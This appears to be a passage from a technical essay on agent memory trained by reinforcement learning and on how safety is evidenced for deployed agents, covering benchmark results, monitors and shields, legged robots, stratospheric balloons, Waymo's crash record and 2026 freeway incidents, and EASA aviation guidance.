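Most memory systems store a single conclusion about each fact. If an agent notes that a service has failed, it stops calling the service and never gets the reply that would prove the note wrong. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with a score. A new candidate starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports a candidate with score $p$, the score becomes

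$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the evidence. A score of 0.7 and a strength of 0.6 give a new score of 0.88. If an observation supports a rival candidate instead, the score drops to 0.25. When the agent looks up a fact, it sees the candidates together with their scores.

BeliefMem's rules differ from Bayes' rule in ways that matter for safety. The scores of rival candidates need not add up to one, and a single contrary observation outweighs any amount of earlier support. If an agent in the Tiger problem hears four sounds from the left and then one from the right, the tiger is on the left with probability 99.5% by Bayes' rule. BeliefMem's rules would give "left" a score of 0.25 and "right" a score of at least 0.7. Such rules make more sense for facts that change, such as a user's preferences. Liao and colleagues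 state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and that the method is not formally guaranteed to converge to the truth.

Results for the memory system BeliefMem appeared in May 2026. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, an agent built on Qwen3-Next-80B completed 22% of tasks without memory, 54% with ReadAgent (the best earlier memory system) and 60% with BeliefMem. The 60% comes from the best of six amounts of stored experience. With three of the other five amounts, BeliefMem scored below ReadAgent. On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem with GPT-4o-mini scored 42.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with a published score of 41.0 for Mem0.

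Tests that removed parts of BeliefMem give better evidence for the idea. When the memory kept only the likeliest candidate for each fact, success on ALFWorld fell from 60% to 29%. When it kept all the candidates but hid their scores from the agent, success fell only to 52%, so keeping the alternatives mattered more than scoring them. Liao and colleagues also planted 102 wrong conclusions and then supplied both correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the wrong conclusions as a memory that stored single conclusions.

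### Training the memory by reinforcement learning

External memory often fails to help, He and colleagues suggest, because the agent and the memory system weren't trained together. Reinforcement learning can train them together if the model writes its own memory. The reward for finishing the task then also trains the model to write useful notes, so the designer doesn't have to define what a good note is.

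In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer several questions by searching. After each search, the model rewrites its notes and the program deletes all older text except the original instructions. The model was rewarded only for exactly correct answers, not for keeping its notes short. It trained on two questions at a time. When it had to answer 16, its context peaked at an average of about 1,040 tokens, against 3,840 for a model twice its size that kept the full history and did not have this training. It answered an average of 1.97 questions correctly, against 0.57 for the larger model.

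That is about a 3.5-fold gain, but from a very low base. The trained model answered 35% of questions correctly when a task had two and only 12% when it had 16. The limit of 20 turns per task probably contributed to the drop, because many questions take more than one search.

Memory can last much longer in a simpler setting. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to read a document in 5,000-token pieces and overwrite a 1,024-token memory after each one. This requires a window of about 8,000 tokens. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it is used to train every memory update that led to the answer. The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long. The table gives accuracy in percent on longer and shorter documents, as of July 2025.

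| Document length in tokens | 7,000 | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with a window of 1 million tokens | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0 | Not tested |

MemAgent rewrites its memory about 700 times for the longest documents, yet its accuracy fell by less than ten points. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure lost much more accuracy as documents grew. Errors in a memory therefore don't have to accumulate quickly. But MemAgent has two advantages that most agents lack: it is given the question from the start, and its actions don't affect what it reads next.

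In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained agents that repair software and summarise their history whenever their context window is nearly full. When the researchers changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

A summary may pay off only many thousands of tokens later, so training has to assign credit over long distances. CompactionRL splits each run into segments at the summaries and trains on each segment separately. A simple calculation would treat the final reward as if it arrived at the end of every segment, which gives early summaries too much credit. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the estimated benefit $A$ of each token by a factor that shrinks with the number $N$ of tokens the model writes in later segments:

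$$\hat A = (\gamma\lambda)^{N} A.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how far back credit reaches, as in TD(λ). The next table gives July 2026 results for GLM-4.5-Air on 200 SWE-bench tasks. In every row, the agent had an 80,000-token window and could write up to three summaries during the test.

| Reinforcement learning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 59.8% |
| On runs without summaries | 62.5% |
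| On runs with summaries, but without training the summaries themselves | 64.5% |
| On runs with summaries, including the summaries themselves | 66.4% |

Each step adds only about two points, and repeated tests of the same model had standard deviations of up to 2.4 points, so the total gain is more certain than the gain from any one step. An agent trained and tested with a context window twice as long and no summaries solved 64.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the full method raised success from 21.3% to 26.2%. The method's developers have since used it in training the larger GLM-5.2.

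Luo and colleagues let the agent keep its notes in ordinary files. In September 2026 they reported that 12,800 training episodes had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average success rate over four kinds of task from 17.4% to 54.4%. Training the same model with CompactionRL's method gave 48.0%. In shopping tasks with six dependent sessions, success rose from 11.6% to 97.1%. MemoryArena's low shopping scores therefore probably don't reflect a fixed limit of small models, although this agent had trained on the same kind of tasks as those in the test.

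Better note-taking may explain only part of these gains. The agent saved, retrieved and used a note in only 21% of episodes late in training, up from 8% early on, not counting the files it had to write each time its context was replaced.

Another agent in the same experiment had six special memory tools instead of files, and averaged 25.3%. It tried the tools in 53 of 261,941 responses and never went through all the steps of saving a note, retrieving it and using it. Before training, the model gave file commands a much higher probability than the unfamiliar tools, and an agent can't learn the value of an action it almost never tries. These initial preferences may also help explain why 12,800 episodes were enough, because a model trained on computer code starts with good guesses, so the worst-case bounds on learning in POMDPs don't apply to it.

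### Why shields and controller extraction do not transfer directly

These experiments measure how well agents complete tasks, and none of the scores estimates how often an agent does harm. The closest thing to a safety violation is a broken rule in one MemoryArena task, where the instructions warned against combining a compact soundbar with a low-profile wall mount. An agent with retrieval was given the rule, but its search didn't return the record of the compact soundbar it had already bought, and it bought a low-profile mount. An agent with the full text bought a suitable mount.

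A belief-support shield would have prevented this mistake, because it blocks any action that is unsafe in at least one state consistent with the agent's history. The designer would first have to list the possible soundbars and the mounts that suit each one. A designer could do this for a shop's catalogue, but could not feasibly list the possible states for an agent that can run any command on a computer. He et al. note that the hidden state is difficult to list in advance even in their own tasks.

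A shield that adds up the probabilities of the states in which an action is safe needs correct probabilities, or correct bounds on them. BeliefMem's scores provide neither, because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the conclusion is true 90% of the time.

Controller extraction faces two obstacles. The first is the number of possible memory values. MemAgent's memory resembles that of a finite-state controller, because it has a fixed length and each token comes from a finite vocabulary, but 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can form around $10^{5300}$ different memories. A designer could try to group these into a few nodes. The second obstacle is that there would still be no transition model to combine with the controller, so the designer couldn't build the Markov chain needed to calculate the risk.

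Designers can still enforce narrow rules about anything the surrounding program itself records. If the program keeps a running total of purchases, it can refuse any purchase that would exceed the budget, regardless of what the model has written in its notes. Provided the program is correct and the agent has no other way to pay, this guarantees that the agent stays within the budget, but not that it buys what the user wanted.

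For most other harms, designers have to rely on tests and monitoring. A bound calculated from failure-free tests is valid only if the tasks are independent, which is doubtful when an agent has lasting memory, since one wrong note can affect every later task that uses it. He et al. avoid this problem by starting each task with an empty memory, but such a test can't show what happens as notes build up over months of use.

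A monitor, either a person or a second model, reviews the agent's actions and can stop those that look harmful. It can also read the agent's notes because they are text, whereas an LSTM's memory is a vector of numbers. However, the notes may omit something the agent should have recorded, and the monitor may have no more information than the agent about the hidden state. Designers would have to measure how often the monitor misses a harmful action.

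## Evidence from robots, balloons and vehicles in use

Engineers have used trained agents on mountain paths, in the upper atmosphere and on busy roads, although nobody can list every possible state of these environments. The evidence that these agents are safe comes mainly from how often they have failed so far, rather than from proofs.

### Legged robots that feel their way

Cameras and laser scanners can't show a walking robot how slippery the ground is or whether it will give way, and plants, snow or water can hide the surface from them. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) therefore controlled ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using only joint readings and a sensor that measures the body's rotation and acceleration.

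Reinforcement learning from these readings alone did not succeed within a reasonable training time, so the researchers used distillation. In simulation, an expert learned to walk with access to the shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces. A student then learned to reproduce the expert's actions and its internal summary of the terrain, using only a recent history of the robot's own readings. Training it to match the summary pushed the student to infer terrain it could not observe directly. The simulator kept adjusting the terrain to be challenging but passable, with a target success rate between 50% and 90%.

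The student's behaviour at a 16.8 cm step is an example of this inference. On flat ground the robot lifts its front feet only about 13 cm, so a foot hits the step. On the next swing the robot lifts that foot as high as 22.5 cm and clears the step, a reflex that nobody programmed. Lee and colleagues could also decode an estimate of the terrain, with its uncertainty, from the network's internal values.

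Distillation failed on the frozen lake because the expert never had to look for the weak ice. A walking robot learns about the ground just by stepping on it, which may be why distillation worked so well here.

The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the real robots crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water without further tuning. The new controller averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 on mud, while an established conventional controller averaged 0.20 on both. These averages overstate the conventional controller's performance because they cover only the periods when the robot was walking successfully. When the robot fell, a person set it upright and the measurement resumed.

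The new controller also drove two robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. This is weak evidence that failures are rare, because if the missions count as four independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 53% per mission at 95% confidence.

The robots also depended on someone else to choose a safe direction. Lee and colleagues warn that the robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. The robot learns about the ground only when a foot lands on it, so a longer memory wouldn't help. Until then, its history of observations is consistent with both solid ground and a drop. A belief-support shield would have to forbid every step forward unless a map or another sensor ruled out a drop. The missing information also reduces performance, since a robot that has to feel its way must walk cautiously.

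Miki and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave the robot measurements of the terrain ahead. These can be badly wrong, for example when tall grass looks like solid ground. According to *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022), the network learns how much to rely on them, starting from a controller that can walk without them. The robot completed an hour-long Alpine hike in the time recommended for people. Training included artificial errors in the height measurements, so the robot's ability to recognise a bad measurement depends on how closely those errors resemble real ones.

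Robots have since become much more agile. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a single policy, running on the robot's own sensors and computer, that crosses stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches. The robot briefly reaches 6 metres per second while dropping down from obstacles. This speed and variety are evidence of performance, but estimating the risk of a fall would require a count of all attempts and falls under stated conditions.

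### Balloons in uncertain winds

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained for the balloons of Loon, a company that provided internet access from the stratosphere. A Loon balloon has no propeller and steers only by rising or sinking, so to stay near a point on the ground it has to find an altitude where the wind blows the right way. It measures the wind at its own altitude, but for other altitudes it depends on forecasts, which are often wrong.

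A statistical model combined the forecast with the balloon's measurements to estimate the wind at many altitudes and the uncertainty of each estimate. The network took these hand-built features as input. They served as an approximate belief about the winds, so the network didn't need recurrent memory to infer the winds from its history. The engineers trained the network in simulation on past weather with random variations added.

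In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific Ocean, the new controller kept balloons near their target more of the time than Loon's previous controller. The experiment measured performance and doesn't bound the risk of losing a balloon. The approach worked because the engineers knew in advance which hidden quantity mattered, whereas drivers face many more kinds of hidden state.

### Waymo's record on the road

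A driverless car can't observe another driver's intentions or a pedestrian behind a parked van. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is the largest case considered here with published safety statistics. Its system combines camera, laser and radar readings over time, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports the 82% reduction as 841 fewer injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human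 drivers would have had about 1,026.

With 185 crashes, chance alone would rarely shift the count by more than about 15%, so if the human figure is right, the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%. The larger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, helps with this question. It covered roughly 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

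The results behind that average differ widely between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. San Francisco's streets may be harder for Waymo's cars, or its human drivers may crash less in comparable conditions. Either way, the average is a poor guide to how the cars will compare with human drivers in a new city.

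### How much of Waymo's driving comes from reinforcement learning

Waymo's publications show that it uses reinforcement learning, but not how much this contributes to the finished driver. According to the 2025 post, reinforcement learning takes place during training, in an "inner learning loop" that runs on a simulator and an evaluation system called the Critic, which provides feedback. Waymo (2026) explains that the simulator matters because a recording of traffic doesn't react when the car brakes or swerves, so an agent can't use it to learn the effects of its own actions.

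*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) provides the clearest measurement. It compares a policy trained to imitate human driving, using over 100,000 miles of data from city streets, with one trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning with simple rewards. Imitation alone did well in easy situations, but adding reinforcement learning cut failures in the hardest ones by more than 38%. Human drivers rarely get into such situations, so recordings of their driving contain few examples to copy.

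This experiment tested one research policy, not the cars now on the road. Those cars also check the driving system's outputs for safety while they drive, and remote staff can help when a car has trouble. Waymo's crash record is therefore evidence about the whole service, and it does not show how safe a policy trained by reinforcement learning would be without the checks and the staff.

### The construction closures of 2026

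On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Separately, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. According to Sataua, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

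Similar incidents in May had led to a first pause in freeway rides. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the department found that cars were still entering construction zones.

Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and no car collided with anything. The company and the regulator can therefore both be right, because a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything does not add to the crash count, however dangerous the mistake was. The incidents also show why runs may not be independent. Three cars made the same kind of mistake at the same place, which is much more likely when the cars share software than when each has its own human driver.

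To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The regulator wants evidence about these conditions specifically, so more miles with a low average crash rate would not be enough.

### How a good average hides a rare condition

Suppose a hidden condition, such as an unusual type of road closure, occurs once in 1,000 trips. In a million trips, a car would face it about 1,000 times. If the car handled it wrongly 5% of the time, it would make about 50 of these mistakes, and 99.995% of trips would still be free of them.

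The next table shows how much a million independent trips without a failure would establish about a fixed policy in conditions of different rarity.

| How often the condition occurs | Expected tests in a million trips | 95% upper bound on the failure rate when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Every trip | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| Once in 1,000 trips | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Once in 100,000 trips | 10 | 26% |
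| Once in a million trips | 1 | 95% |

The rarest condition is expected to come up only once in testing, and there is a 37% chance that it won't come up at all. Even with one test, the bound is nearly worthless. Waymo's fleet, which provides more than half a million rides a week, would encounter such a condition about once every two weeks.

This matters less for the average risk, because a condition that rare can't cause many failures per million trips, but it matters a great deal if the condition becomes more common. When a company expands from city streets to freeways, or from Phoenix to a city with heavy snow, its cars meet each hidden condition more or less often than before, so failures that barely affected the average risk could come to account for most of it.

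Software changes also weaken the evidence from past driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that Waymo's cars may now differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. After an update that changes how cars respond to closures, only closures met since the update directly test the new behaviour. The older miles remain useful only to the extent that the update did not change the rest of the driving.

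Simulation can supply many more tests. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of virtual miles and that the company uses a generative model to create camera and laser readings for events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. A simulator can repeat a rare event thousands of times, but the results carry over to the road only if the simulated event looks and unfolds like the real one. Someone also has to think of the event or have a method that finds it. Similarly, nobody can count how often a car met a hidden condition on the road if neither its software nor the people who review its records detected the condition.

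### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that covers a system's whole operational design domain (the full range of conditions in which it is supposed to work), not just good average performance. EASA (2026) advises other authorities to ask whether a developer's evidence includes abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the developer will detect unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. It also says that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

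*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one method that EASA suggests for finding gaps in the data. Developers divide the range of conditions into boxes and check that they have enough data in each. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions, each split into ten ranges, give ten billion boxes. An agent with a memory makes the task harder, because two flights in the same box can have different histories and the agent may act differently in each. If developers leave out a condition such as glare, they can fill every box and still have too little data on it.

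*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical tests alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. It points to formal verification as a complement. In an early success, researchers used a solver called Reluplex to prove ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Like other checks of single decisions, such proofs don't by themselves establish that a whole flight will be safe.

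Whether EASA admits reinforcement learning depends on the document:

| Document | Date | Status in September 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance | Left for a later issue |
| First proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Comments closed; EASA's responses still to come | Left for a later extension |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August | Included |

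The 2024 guidance deals mostly with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Even for supervised learning, EASA said it would not at first accept any machine-learning component at the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposed rules also cover unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, and that EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning later.

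The 2026 draft adds reinforcement learning and what EASA calls "advanced automation", including operations with no human user present. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes a second set of proposed rules, due in September, that will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's draft guidance therefore covers reinforcement learning, but its proposed rules do not yet, and inclusion in the draft doesn't amount to approval of any system.

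### Failures and interventions that go unrecorded

Companies and researchers choose which field trials to publish, and they have reason to favor successful ones. A walking controller that fails in 30% of missions still has a 24% chance of completing four in a row. If ten teams each ran four missions with such a controller, two or three would probably have a perfect record to report. A reader who saw only those reports would greatly underestimate the risk. Waymo's figures are less prone to this bias because they cover all its driverless miles up to a given date.

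Interventions can hide failures even in a complete record. If automatic checks and remote staff catch 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, one recorded crash corresponds to 100 errors by the policy. Passengers benefit from these checks too, so the hidden errors are no objection to using the whole system. But we can learn little from the record about what would happen if the company relied on fewer staff, or if its staff had to help many cars at once.

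A fallback may also fail in the same situations as the policy. A car can stop or request help when it detects that its estimate is uncertain. If it wrongly classifies a closed lane as open, it may detect no uncertainty and do neither, and staff who wait for a request would not see the problem. To judge how much protection a fallback gives, outsiders would need to know how often it activated, how often it should have activated but didn't, and what the car's sensors showed at the time.
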